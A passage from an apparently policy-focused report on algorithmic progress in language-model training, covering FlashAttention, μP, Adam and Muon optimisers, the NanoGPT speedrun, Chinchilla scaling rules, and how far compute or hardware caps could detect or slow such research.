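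Training needs the weights a second time, when the computer works backwards through the network to find out how to adjust the parameters. FlashAttention recalculates them instead of storing them, which costs extra arithmetic. Dao and colleagues measured the effect on the attention calculation in a medium-sized GPT-2 model on an A100:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billion FLOP) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
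| Main-memory traffic (GB) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic than standard attention in less than a fifth of the time. Earlier researchers had tried to save FLOP by approximating attention, but many of their methods ran no faster because they ignored memory traffic. The gain for a whole training run is smaller than for attention alone and depends on the comparison. Using FlashAttention, Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 three times as fast as existing software did, but trained BERT-large only 15% faster than a record-setting run.

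FlashAttention does little to weaken a compute threshold. It has an indirect effect, because the memory it saves lets developers train on longer passages, which improved GPT-2's predictions. A hardware cap is more vulnerable, because if a run goes three times as fast, 100 chips can do in a month what used to take 300.

Researchers are still reworking the same calculation. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, replace the running maximum with a fixed number where they can, so the chip no longer has to correct earlier blocks. This and other changes raised average speed by 7.3% over FlashAttention-4 on a recent Nvidia chip, although one of the four types of calculation became 1.5% slower.

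### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Before training a model, developers choose its *learning rate*, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Training is slow if the rate is too low and fails if it is too high. The best rate usually changes with the model's *width*, the number of units in each layer. In one test network in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), the best rate changed by roughly a factor of ten as the width grew from 256 to 8,192. Developers therefore couldn't simply tune a small model and copy its settings to a large one.

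Maximal update parametrisation, or μP, is a set of rules for changing the settings with width so that they can. The simplest example in *Tensor Programs V* is a network with a single input x and one layer of n units. U is the list of input weights, V is the list of output weights, and the output is a sum over the units:

f(x) = VᵀU x

By the usual convention, each weight in U starts as a random number of typical size 1, and each weight in V as one of typical size 1/√n. The n products of these weights differ in sign and largely cancel, so the output starts at a reasonable size. One training step with a learning rate of 1 adds θU to V and θV to U, where θ is a number, so the new output includes the term θUᵀU x. UᵀU is a sum of n squares, which can't cancel, so it is about n. The term is therefore about 256θx in the narrow network and 8,192θx in the wide one, so a learning rate that suits the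 narrow network makes the wide one diverge.

μP solves this by giving each part of the model its own rule. Lowering the learning rate everywhere would leave other parts of a large model, such as the numbers that represent each word, hardly learning. In the example, V starts at a typical size of 1/n, its learning rate is divided by n, and the learning rate of U is multiplied by n. The troublesome term becomes θ(1/n)UᵀU x, or about θx at any width. For the hidden layers of a network trained with Adam, the optimiser discussed below, μP makes the learning rate inversely proportional to width.

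*Tensor Programs V* tested many combinations of training settings on a small model and used the best ones to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. The small model was the same network with its width cut from 4,096 to 256, which left about 40 million parameters. The search used 7% as much compute as training the large model. Trying ten combinations in full runs of the large model would have used ten times as much compute as training it once. The new model did better than the original on most of the reported tests and about as well as a GPT-3 model twice its size.

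The team disclosed flaws in the comparison. They retrained the original model as a baseline but mistakenly gave it a different kind of attention from the new model. They also had to train the new model with higher-precision arithmetic because lower precision kept causing failures. Some of the improvement may come from these differences. The 7% figure also applies only to the search for settings, so it does not mean that a given ability takes 14 times less training compute.

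Theory explains only part of why the method works. The method is useful only if the best settings stabilise at a small width while the model keeps improving as it gets wider. The experiments in *Tensor Programs V* showed that both happen, but the team couldn't explain why. The derivation also covers only width, and the evidence that settings carry over to deeper models or longer training is purely experimental. According to *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025), μP's core assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training, and much of the later benefit depends on a particular form of weight decay, the practice of steadily shrinking the parameters.

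### A flawed proof that changed little

Adam, published in 2014, is an *optimiser*, the procedure that decides how to adjust each parameter after every batch of training examples. It uses the gradient, the slope of the error with respect to a parameter, and keeps two running averages for each parameter: m for the gradient and v for its square. At each step it changes the parameter x as follows, where α is the basic step size:

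x_new = x − α × m/√v

Dividing by √v gives parameters with small gradients larger steps than they would otherwise get. Two settings, β₁ and β₂, determine how slowly old gradients fade from m and v.

The original Adam paper included a proof that the algorithm *converges*, meaning that in a standard class of simple problems its average error approaches that of the best fixed choice. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019; first presented in 2018) showed that the proof is wrong. The proof assumes that the effective step size, α/√v, never grows, but v is a running average, so it can fall, which makes the steps larger.

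They also gave a simple problem in which Adam fails. A single parameter x must stay between −1 and 1, and the slope of the error is C on every third step and −1 on the other two. If C = 3, the slopes add up to +1 over three steps, so the best choice is x = −1. With β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1, as their example prescribes for this C, the large slope makes v large, which shrinks its own step. Once the averages settle, the large slope moves x left by about 1.05α, while the two small slopes move it right by 0.76α and 0.97α. So x drifts right until it reaches 1, the worst possible value. Ordinary gradient descent, which doesn't divide by √v, would move x left, toward −1.

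Reddi and colleagues proposed a variant called AMSGrad that never lets its version of v fall. Tran and Le (2019) argued in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* that its proof was also flawed, and supplied a new one. Most developers kept using Adam or the closely related AdamW. Reddi and colleagues had proved that for any settings with β₁ < √β₂, there is a problem on which Adam fails. GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 all used β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, which meet that condition.

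Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, attribute this to the order in which the problem and the settings are chosen. Reddi and colleagues fixed β₁ and β₂ first and then constructed a problem on which Adam fails with those settings, whereas a developer starts with the problem and can adjust the settings until training works. Zhang and colleagues prove that when the problem comes first, Adam reaches or comes near a point where the slope of the error is zero, provided that β₂ is large enough for the problem and β₁ < √β₂. Smaller batches of data require a higher β₂.

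*On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) has since strengthened the negative result too. It shows that, for every fixed pair of settings, Adam fails on some problem of the same three-step kind with slopes no larger than 3. Both theorems can be true because they address different questions. Neither can be used to predict how well Adam will train a particular language model, which developers learned by training models.

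A proof is more useful on its own when it shows that two calculations are equivalent. FlashAttention provably gives the same output as standard attention for every model and every text, so developers don't have to train a model to check whether it harms quality. The proof holds only for exact arithmetic, but chips round numbers. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) analyses training failures that occur when developers combine FlashAttention with low-precision arithmetic.

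### Muon and recent theory

Muon, an optimiser that Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a recent change to how developers train large models that has a clear theoretical basis. The optimiser Adam treats every parameter separately, although most parameters belong to matrices that transform one list of numbers into another. If training changes a matrix by Δ, the size of the change in its output is at most the length of the input times the *spectral norm* of Δ, which is the largest factor by which Δ can stretch any input. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses work by Bernstein and Newhouse to derive the change that lowers the error fastest for a given spectral norm. This change keeps the directions in the gradient matrix but gives them all equal strength. Muon does this to a running total of gradients, using a short series of matrix multiplications that suits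 AI chips. Limiting the largest change to any single parameter, instead of the spectral norm, leads approximately to Adam.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, adopted Muon for its latest main series of models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, from another Chinese company, as trained with Muon. It gives the claim that Muon is about twice as efficient as AdamW because it reaches the same loss in roughly half the steps. If this gain held in the largest runs, it would directly weaken a compute threshold, unlike the gain from FlashAttention.

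But the factor of 2 comes from training runs, not the derivation. Much of the theory also came after Muon's success. *A Note on the Convergence of Muon and Further* (Li and Hong, 2025) analysed Muon because it had already attracted attention for training large models. *Convergence of Spectral Descent for Non-smooth Optimization*, which claims the first guarantee for Muon-type optimisers on problems whose error has sharp corners, appeared in May 2026, a month before *DeepSeek-V4*. Heilman and Mohanty's negative result also covers Muon. μP doesn't fully solve the problem of choosing Muon's learning rate either. According to *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026), the best value still drifts noticeably with width.

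AI systems now help with this kind of mathematics. Heilman and Mohanty credit ChatGPT 5.5 in their acknowledgements with helping to prepare their paper, but they don't say what it contributed. The paper is evidence that AI can assist theoretical research, but not that an AI-assisted derivation has made frontier training cheaper, because its result concerns the limits of existing optimisers.

### Methods that need chips but few operations

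*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind two openly documented models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute the original experiments used. Nine of the innovations needed a negligible number of operations. Eight of these are more efficient ways to do mathematically equivalent calculations, and the ninth is SentencePiece, a program for splitting text into tokens.

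Testing a method can require many chips even if it takes few operations. ZeRO, for example, splits the data a training run must hold in memory across many chips. A team can show on paper that this doesn't change the result of training, but has to run the method briefly on a cluster to see whether it is fast. The table gives the speed of each team's hardware in TFLOP/s (trillions of operations a second) and the equivalent number of H100 chips, at about 1,000 TFLOP/s each.

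| Innovation | Hardware (TFLOP/s) | Equivalent in H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| SentencePiece | Not given | Not given |
| Warp specialisation | 4.5 | Less than 1 |
| Pipeline parallelism (2023 version) | 4,992 | 5 |
| Breadth-first pipeline parallelism | 8,000 | 8 |
| ZeRO-Offload | 16,000 | 16 |
| ZeRO | 50,000 | 50 |
| Fully sharded data parallelism | 79,872 | 80 |
| Sequence parallelism and selective recomputation | 349,440 | 350 |
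| PTD-P | 479,232 | 480 |

FlashAttention isn't among the nine, although it is also mathematically equivalent to the method it replaced. Dao and colleagues trained several models to demonstrate its benefits. Barnett puts their total at 6.22×10^20 FLOP, but a team with less compute could have checked the method using fewer FLOP.

A cap on total operations would hardly have affected the nine. A hardware cap of eight H100 chips would have ruled out the tests that the teams ran for at least five of them, though some of those teams might have managed with a smaller cluster. These five depended on access to many chips at once, so they resemble large-scale experiments as much as work on paper.

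### Seeing, identifying and stopping a derivation

A regulator has little chance of seeing theoretical research while it happens. Researchers can work out a derivation in a notebook, a draft, a few messages or a conversation, none of which requires a purchase or a permit. Payroll records show that a company employs mathematicians but not what they have worked out. If a researcher uses a chatbot, the provider may have a transcript, but the researcher can run a model privately instead. Publication makes the work visible, but usually too late to contain it. For example, Dao and colleagues released FlashAttention's code with their paper, and anyone can install the software for μP with a single command.

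Identifying an important advance is hard even with the full text. The paper that introduced Adam has nearly 250,000 citations, yet an error in its proof went uncorrected for several years, and the proof of the proposed fix contained another. An official judging an unpublished draft would have far less help from other readers, and couldn't determine the size of a gain like Muon's from the mathematics alone. Looking for the decisive idea in earlier work is no easier. For example, Dao and colleagues describe the two main techniques in FlashAttention as well established.

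The four laws don't cover discoveries, and Barnett suggests that governments would probably have to combine compute caps with other measures, such as legal frameworks, to manage algorithmic progress. Testing a method uses compute, but many tests use too little for a compute-based rule to apply. The models that Dao and colleagues trained used about 6 × 10^20 FLOP combined, less than the proposed treaty would allow in a single run without approval.

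That leaves regulators with the point where developers use the theory, but μP shows that theory can also reduce the activity they could observe there. A developer who tunes a large model's hyperparameters directly needs repeated runs on a large cluster, which an inspector could notice. With μP, the developer can tune them on a model with 40 million parameters and use the large cluster only for the final run.

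## Small-scale experiments

Developers usually try a new method on small models first. A useful test can cost less than a hundred dollars, while training a large model can take millions of chip-hours. Many of the methods used in today's largest models began with tests of this size, and several came from universities.

### How a small experiment works

A researcher takes a working training recipe, changes one component and trains both versions until they reach the same loss. The original version's compute divided by the changed version's is the compute-equivalent gain at that size. The researcher then repeats the comparison at a few larger sizes. Suppose the gain is 1.4 at 10^18 FLOP, 1.5 at 10^19 and 1.6 at 10^20. Extending that trend predicts a gain of 2.0 at 10^24 FLOP, but nobody has tested the trend above 10^20 FLOP.

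*Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI used such tests to design a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters. To decide how many experts to include, the team trained small models with different total numbers of experts. Every model used eight experts per token, so the arithmetic per token stayed the same. To reach a loss of 1.5, a model with 64 experts needed 1.69 times as much compute as one with 384, and a model with 256 needed 1.15 times as much. More experts also complicate the training software, and the team settled on 384.

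In another set of tests, with 1.2×10^20 to 9×10^20 FLOP per run, the team doubled the number of attention heads, the parallel copies of the attention mechanism in each layer. Loss fell by only 0.5% to 1.2%. In the full model, going from 64 heads to 128 would have increased the operations needed to process very long texts by 83%, so the team kept 64. K2 itself took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train, counting only the parameters active for each token. That is over 3,000 times as much as the largest of these tests.

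### What 36 innovations cost to develop

Barnett's catalogue lists 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, most of which required researchers to train models. Because Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 build on earlier models, he went through the documentation of five models in all, counting only methods that the developers had used. For each innovation, he found the original paper and estimated the total number of operations needed to train every model in it. He also recorded the combined peak speed of the chips. When a paper left out details, he sometimes got the figures from its authors.

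"Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the Transformer, is a good example of progress from small-scale experiments. Training all its models, including those that tested variations of the design, took 4×10^19 FLOP in total. The team used one machine with eight P100 chips, whose combined peak speed of about 85 TFLOP/s is less than a tenth of a single H100's.

A machine with eight H100s has a peak of about 8×10^15 FLOP/s. Training runs never reach the peak, but at 40% utilisation the machine does 3.2×10^15 operations a second, or about 8×10^21 in a month. At that rate, it could repeat all the experiments in the Transformer paper in about three and a half hours.

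Repeating the Transformer experiments would also be cheap, at about $83. This estimate assumes a price of $24 an hour for eight H100s, based on a run that beat the largest GPT-2 model after 3.04 hours and cost about $73 (AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison 2026). OpenAI spent roughly $43,000 training the original GPT-2 in 2019.

Later innovations used much more compute. Barnett found that the FLOP used per innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), excluding nine innovations that needed a negligible number of operations. Hardware speed grew 2.14-fold a year (interval 1.44 to 2.76). Computing power per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers must also have roughly doubled their spending each year.

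### What a cap would have ruled out

Barnett then looked at which innovations researchers could have developed under a compute cap. Capping total operations at GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would capping hardware at eight H100s. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The table applies his estimates to four possible caps on total operations. Nine innovations needed negligible FLOP, so they count as allowed under every cap, even though some of them needed large clusters.

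| Cap on total operations | Innovations within the cap, out of 36 | Time to use it up on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 14 | 9 hours |
| 10^21 FLOP | 18 | 3.6 days |
| 10^22 FLOP | 24 | 36 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 | 1 year |

A real cap would probably be looser than these numbers imply, because the allowance might reset. One of Barnett's examples is a limit of 10^21 FLOP a month. A team could use 1.2×10^22 FLOP over a year under that limit, enough for 25 of the 36 innovations.

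The evidence on hardware caps is weaker. Barnett could find the hardware for only 23 innovations, and 14 of these fit within eight H100s. Of the 12 innovations that used more than 10^22 FLOP, 10 lack a hardware figure. The most demanding work is therefore largely missing from the hardware analysis, so an eight-chip cap might have ruled out more than half of the innovations.

Counting innovations also treats them as equally valuable. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, most of the gain at 2023 scale came from the Transformer, which any of these caps would have allowed, and the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data. Barnett estimates that the experiments behind the Chinchilla rule used 1.05×10^23 FLOP, slightly more than eight H100s can do in a year. The Transformer contributed by far the larger share, so a strict cap might have left most of the gain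 in place. But under such a cap researchers would have seen the Transformer only in small models, and might not have noticed how valuable it was.

Barnett's totals omit the failed experiments that researchers ran before finding something that worked. They also omit most of the later work to check that a method still helps in large models, which can take far more compute than the original research. The catalogue includes some published work from companies with closed models, such as Google DeepMind's Chinchilla rule, but it leaves out post-training and any methods that such companies developed and used only in their own systems. It lists DeepSeek as the developer of 5 of the 17 innovations in DeepSeek's model, which may overstate the company's part because developers tend to cite their own work.

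The leading laboratories had plenty of compute and little reason to save it, which suggests that researchers could have managed with less. Under a cap, they would probably run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for methods that take little compute to develop. Barnett therefore treats his figures as a lower bound on the compute researchers used, but not on the compute they needed.

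If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation (again excluding those with negligible FLOP) will use 10^24 FLOP, and the median hardware will equal about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might then slow progress. Such caps would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025. But the trends describe what researchers chose to use when compute was abundant, so a cap might slow them less than the trends imply.

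Barnett also infers that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states. Sanderson and colleagues support this with DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.788 million chip-hours to train on H800s. A Llama 3.1 model with similar or worse performance took 30.84 million chip-hours on better chips. They note that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. They partly credit DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design and its more compact form of attention, but Barnett estimates that developing these methods took 1.19×10^23 and 1.56×10^23 FLOP, respectively. Eight H100s would need well over a year for either. The case is evidence that a company with restricted access to chips can innovate, but not that it can do so with very few chips.

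### Muon, from a speed contest to a trillion parameters

The optimiser Muon started on a single machine. According to varunneal, a blog about improvements to Muon, it came out of a public contest to train a small GPT model as fast as possible. In early 2024 Karpathy published software that trained the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to a loss of 3.28 in the equivalent of 45 minutes on eight H100s. Contestants try to reach the same loss sooner on the same hardware. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that they had cut the time to 3 minutes by January 2025 and later to 2 minutes 20 seconds. At Karpathy's price, a run of that length costs less than a dollar.

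The contestant who wrote that account doesn't work in AI and found most of the latest improvements in their spare time. One improvement made every training passage start at the beginning of a document. Another replaced a set of 64 adjustable numbers with 56 or 72, which made training faster for reasons nobody fully understands. By the contestant's rough estimates, about a third of the recent savings came from engineering, such as loading data in the background, which saves time but no training compute. The contestant recommends testing any plausible idea immediately instead of predicting whether it will work, which is practical when a test takes a few minutes.

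Teams researching optimisers often compare their own carefully tuned method with a badly tuned old one. A contest also guards against this flaw, because rivals have already tuned the existing method. Keller Jordan, Muon's lead developer, has said that he only trusts speedruns when it comes to claims about new optimisers.

In *Muon optimizer*, Jordan claims that Muon learns over 30% more than AdamW from the same amount of text and adds less than 3% to training time. PyTorch, the project behind a popular library for training models, reports that Muon improved training speed by 35% in the contest and by about 25% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them* compared optimisers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found that Muon and similar methods made each training step up to 30–40% more effective than well-tuned AdamW did.

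In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues at Moonshot (2025) found that Muon's advantage shrank as they increased the size of the model and the amount of training text. Some weights grew so large that the chips could no longer store them precisely. The team fixed this by adding weight decay. In a test with 800 million parameters and 100 billion tokens, the original Muon learned faster at first than the version with weight decay but ended with a higher loss.

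They also had to change the size of Muon's steps. For a matrix with A rows and B columns, the typical change to each parameter is

1/√max(A, B)

before multiplying by the learning rate. For a square matrix with 1,024 rows this is 1/32, but with 16,384 rows it is 1/128, so the larger matrix learns four times more slowly. Liu and colleagues multiply the step by 0.2 × √max(A, B), which makes its typical size 0.2 in both cases. AdamW's steps are usually between 0.2 and 0.4, so developers can reuse the learning rate they have already found for AdamW.

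With these changes, Muon reportedly matched AdamW using about 52% of the training FLOP, about a 1.9-fold gain in compute efficiency. The researchers then used Muon to train Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token, on 5.7 trillion tokens. That training run took roughly 10^23 FLOP, so Muon had moved from small-scale to large-scale experiments within about a year.

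While developing K2, Kimi Team trained a 53-billion-parameter model with Muon, and its largest attention scores quickly passed 1,000. Scores that large can cause sudden jumps in loss or make training fail, and in the team's experience they occur more often with Muon than with AdamW. One existing remedy doesn't work with K2's form of attention, and another acts only after the underlying numbers have grown too large.

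The team's solution, called QK-Clip, checks the largest score S in each attention head after every step. If S exceeds a limit τ, the software shrinks the weights that produce the scores by a total factor of

γ = τ/S

If the limit is 100 and a score reaches 400, γ is the limit divided by the score, or 1/4. A score is the product of a query and a key, so in ordinary attention the software halves the weights behind each. The same input would then produce a score of 100. K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. Its largest scores stayed at the limit for about the first 30% of training and then fell on their own.

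K2 ranked fifth overall on LMArena, a public leaderboard, in July 2025. Kimi Team relies on Moonshot's earlier comparisons for Muon's efficiency, so the claimed twofold gain was measured on smaller models than K2. Other developers have since adopted Moonshot's version of Muon. *MeqMuon* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 uses the same correction for matrix size, with 0.18 instead of 0.2. PyTorch's standard library now includes both Jordan's version and Moonshot's, and a developer can choose between them with one setting.

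### When small tests mislead

A developer who had copied Muon from the contest into a very large model might have concluded that it didn't work. But small experiments can reveal such problems if researchers run them long enough. The 800-million-parameter test that showed the need for weight decay took about 5×10^20 FLOP, or less than two days on eight H100s. The exploding attention scores were harder to find. A model like the one in which Moonshot saw them passes 10^22 FLOP after about 185 billion tokens, a little over 1% of the text used to train K2.

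Small tests tend to miss methods that keep large runs stable, as well as methods such as the Transformer whose efficiency gain grows with compute. QK-Clip, for example, acts only when attention scores become too large, so it would probably have looked useless in a contest run that lasts a few minutes. A laboratory that tests every idea on small models may discard some of its best ones.

The amount of training text can also affect which optimiser works best. In *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Muon gave the largest speedup when models were trained on the amount of text that the Chinchilla rule recommends. With at least eight times as much text, another optimiser, Soap, did better. Developers often train on more text than the rule recommends, so a short test could lead them to choose the wrong optimiser.

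Even within small experiments, the result depends on whether researchers give the optimisers equal data or equal training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on two language models and two image models. Muon won every main comparison that used equal data. With equal time, AdamW won on the language models, and Muon's own calculations took up over half of the training time, although Jordan had claimed an overhead of less than 3%.

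Part of the difference may come from the number of tokens per training step. For a matrix with n rows and n columns, Muon's standard calculation takes five rounds of three matrix multiplications, about 30n³ operations in total. Ordinary training uses about 6n² operations per token on the same matrix. With B tokens per step, Muon's extra work as a share of ordinary training is therefore

30n³ / (6n² × B) = 5n/B

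The contest uses 262,144 tokens per step, so for n = 1,000 the extra work is about 2%, in line with Jordan's claim. With 10,000 tokens per step it would be 50%. Inefficient software can add more. Large models also split their matrices across many chips, and *Dion3* (2026) explains that Muon has to gather the pieces before processing them, whereas Adam can update each piece separately. A contest run uses eight chips in one machine, which can exchange data quickly, so it gives little idea of this overhead.

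The comparison on equal data matters more for a compute threshold. If Muon needs half as many tokens but each step takes longer, a developer can still train the same model with far fewer FLOP, as long as Muon's own calculations are a small share of the total. Under a hardware cap, the extra time per step could cancel the gain.

Some failures at large scale may be predictable from small experiments. Muon uses an approximate calculation to give all the directions in a matrix equal strength, but the approximation works badly for directions that start out very weak. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) tracked models from 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters to see whether the approximation would stay accurate as models grow. In most layers, the strength of the weak directions scales as model size to the power −0.25, so they are about 6 times weaker in a model 1,000 times larger. In some late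 layers the power is as low as −0.96, which makes them about 760 times weaker. The study predicts that the standard calculation will fail in these layers in frontier models unless developers run more rounds of it or tune it better. Liu and colleagues found no benefit from increasing the number of rounds from 5 to 10, but their models may have been too small to need it.

Most of this evidence concerns optimisers, and other kinds of innovation may carry over to large models more reliably or less so. In Muon's case, small experiments led to a useful method, but developers needed larger ones before they could depend on it. A restriction on large experiments would therefore not affect the discovery of methods that begin small, but it would delay their use in the biggest models and make adopting them riskier.

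### Seeing, identifying and stopping an eight-chip experiment

Anyone can rent the hardware for these experiments for $24 an hour, and many organisations have more than the experiments require. Prime Intellect, a start-up, used about 14,000 H200 chip-hours for a similar contest in which AI agents chose the experiments. The agents' runs, about 10,000 in total, took an average of 1.4 chip-hours each. Seven of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue came from universities, and five of these used hardware no faster than three H100s.

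Governments have set their reporting thresholds well above the scale of these experiments. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained very large models. The order provisionally set the threshold at models that needed more than 10^26 FLOP and were trained on a cluster with a peak speed of at least 10^20 FLOP/s, which is 12,500 times the peak speed of a machine with eight H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

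To detect small experiments, a regulator would have to track individual machines. Barnett writes that governments could enforce caps by allocating computing time through central cloud services, requiring chips that count their own operations, or combining a register of chips with technology that verifies their location. Companies already keep billing records for rented machines, but these show hours of use, not what the customer did. For machines that laboratories own, a regulator would need the register or the counters.

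These measures would affect everyone who uses such machines. Barnett's example limit of 10^21 FLOP a month would let a laboratory with eight H100s run them for less than four days each month. His example of a hardware cap, 5,000 TFLOP/s, allows only five H100s, so it would rule out the standard eight-chip machine. A hospital group that trains models to read scans would face the same limits as a group looking for a better optimiser, unless officials granted exemptions, which would require them to examine the research itself.

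The two groups are hard to tell apart because both run long series of matrix multiplications. An inspector would need the code, the results and enough expertise to recognise an important change. The code and results are easy to get for the speed contest, because Jordan's *modded-nanogpt* provides the code, a history of the records and commands for running it. But even specialists who had all of this in 2024 could not know that Muon would work in a model thousands of times larger, because nobody had tried it.

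The account of the contest prompted an argument about whether such work should be public. One reader objected that the forum where it appeared should not help advance AI capabilities, however slightly. The contestant replied that the large laboratories were surely far ahead, and compared the worry to fearing that a school chemistry class would lead to nuclear weapons. Muon is a reason to take the objection more seriously, because it came from the same contest and Moonshot used it in one of the leading open models. A closed laboratory may have had something equally good, but Moonshot could use Muon because Jordan and his colleagues had published it.

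The four existing laws would not let a regulator stop an important small experiment, even if it found one. The remaining option is to regulate the use of the result, and K2 is a difficult case. At about 3×10^24 FLOP, K2 would count as a general-purpose model in the EU, but it falls below the EU's line for presumed systemic risk and far below the American thresholds. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have banned K2's training run, but would have required no approval for the contest runs that produced its optimiser.

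## Large-scale experiments

Researchers need more compute than an eight-chip machine provides to check whether a method still helps in a large model, whether many chips can work together without wasting time, and how far reinforcement learning can improve a model. They have also used large training runs to test rules for dividing a compute budget between a bigger model and more training text. Many developers followed a mistaken rule for about two years, and the researchers who found the better one used more compute than they needed.

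### Dividing compute between model size and text

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. With a fixed compute budget, a developer who doubles N has to halve D. Loss is lowest at an intermediate model size, because a model that is too small can't make full use of the text and one that is too large is trained on too little of it.

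For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted curves to the results. They concluded that, as training compute C increases, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of text as C^0.27. According to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024), this rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

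Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found instead that both should grow at about the same rate, roughly as C^0.5. The two rules diverge quickly as budgets increase:

| Increase in compute | Model size, Kaplan | Text, Kaplan | Model size, Chinchilla | Text, Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 5.4× | 1.9× | 3.2× | 3.2× |
| 1,000× | 155× | 6.5× | 32× | 32× |

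Hoffmann and his colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and estimated the rule in three ways. First, they trained models of various sizes for four different lengths each and noted which size had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6×10^18 to 3×10^21 FLOP, and trained models of different sizes at each one. At each budget, loss fell as model size increased, reached a minimum at the best size, and then rose. Third, they fitted an equation for loss to the results of all the runs, which Ho and colleagues later extended to estimate yearly progress. The three estimates of the exponent relating the best model size to compute were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46.

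In practice the rule comes to about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting D = 20N into the formula for compute gives C = 120N², so the best size is

N = √(C/120)

DeepMind had trained an earlier model, Gopher, with 5.76×10^23 FLOP. The formula gives 69 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens for that budget. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

To test the rule, Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute as Gopher to train a new model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher, and beat Gopher on nearly all their other tests. It was also cheaper to run because it was a quarter of the size. But the comparison didn't fully isolate the effect of the rule, because the team had also replaced the Adam optimizer with AdamW, modified the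 program that splits text into tokens and changed the mix of training text. Because of the cost, they had only two comparable runs at that scale and none at intermediate sizes.

The rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, which isn't always what a developer wants. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers now train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because small models are cheap to run. This takes more training compute than reaching the same loss with a larger model and less text. A developer just above a compute threshold could therefore get below it by training a larger model on less text, but would pay more each time someone used the model.

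### Why Kaplan's rule was wrong

Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected the set-up one step at a time. The table gives the exponent for model size after each step, for models trained on a large collection of web text.

| Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.84 |
| Counting the last layer's compute | 0.71 |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 |
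| Optimiser settings tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.50 |

(Kaplan's own runs gave 0.88, which his team adjusted to 0.73 to allow for the number of tokens per training step.)

The last layer of a language model gives every word in the vocabulary a score. Kaplan's team left this layer out when they counted parameters and compute. That layer accounts for most of the compute in the smallest test models but only about a tenth in the larger ones. Leaving it out makes the best small models look smaller than they are, so the best model size seems to grow faster with compute than it does.

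Training starts with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises gradually. In Kaplan's experiments, the warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. Small models should often have finished training by then, so they needed extra text to get past it. As a result, the best amount of text seemed to grow slowly with compute, and the best model size seemed to grow faster to use the rest of the compute.

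The last correction is to the number of tokens per training step, which Kaplan's team mostly kept at about half a million for every model size. With steps that large, a small model on its best budget trains for only a few hundred steps, which is probably too few. Porian's team chose the tokens per step, the learning rate and Adam's β₂ separately for each model size.

Hoffmann's team had attributed the disagreement to learning-rate decay, which Kaplan's team hadn't matched to the length of each run. But correcting that lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final set-up reached 0.50 without any decay. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that Pearce and Song attributed much of the disagreement to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. It also upholds the Chinchilla rule.

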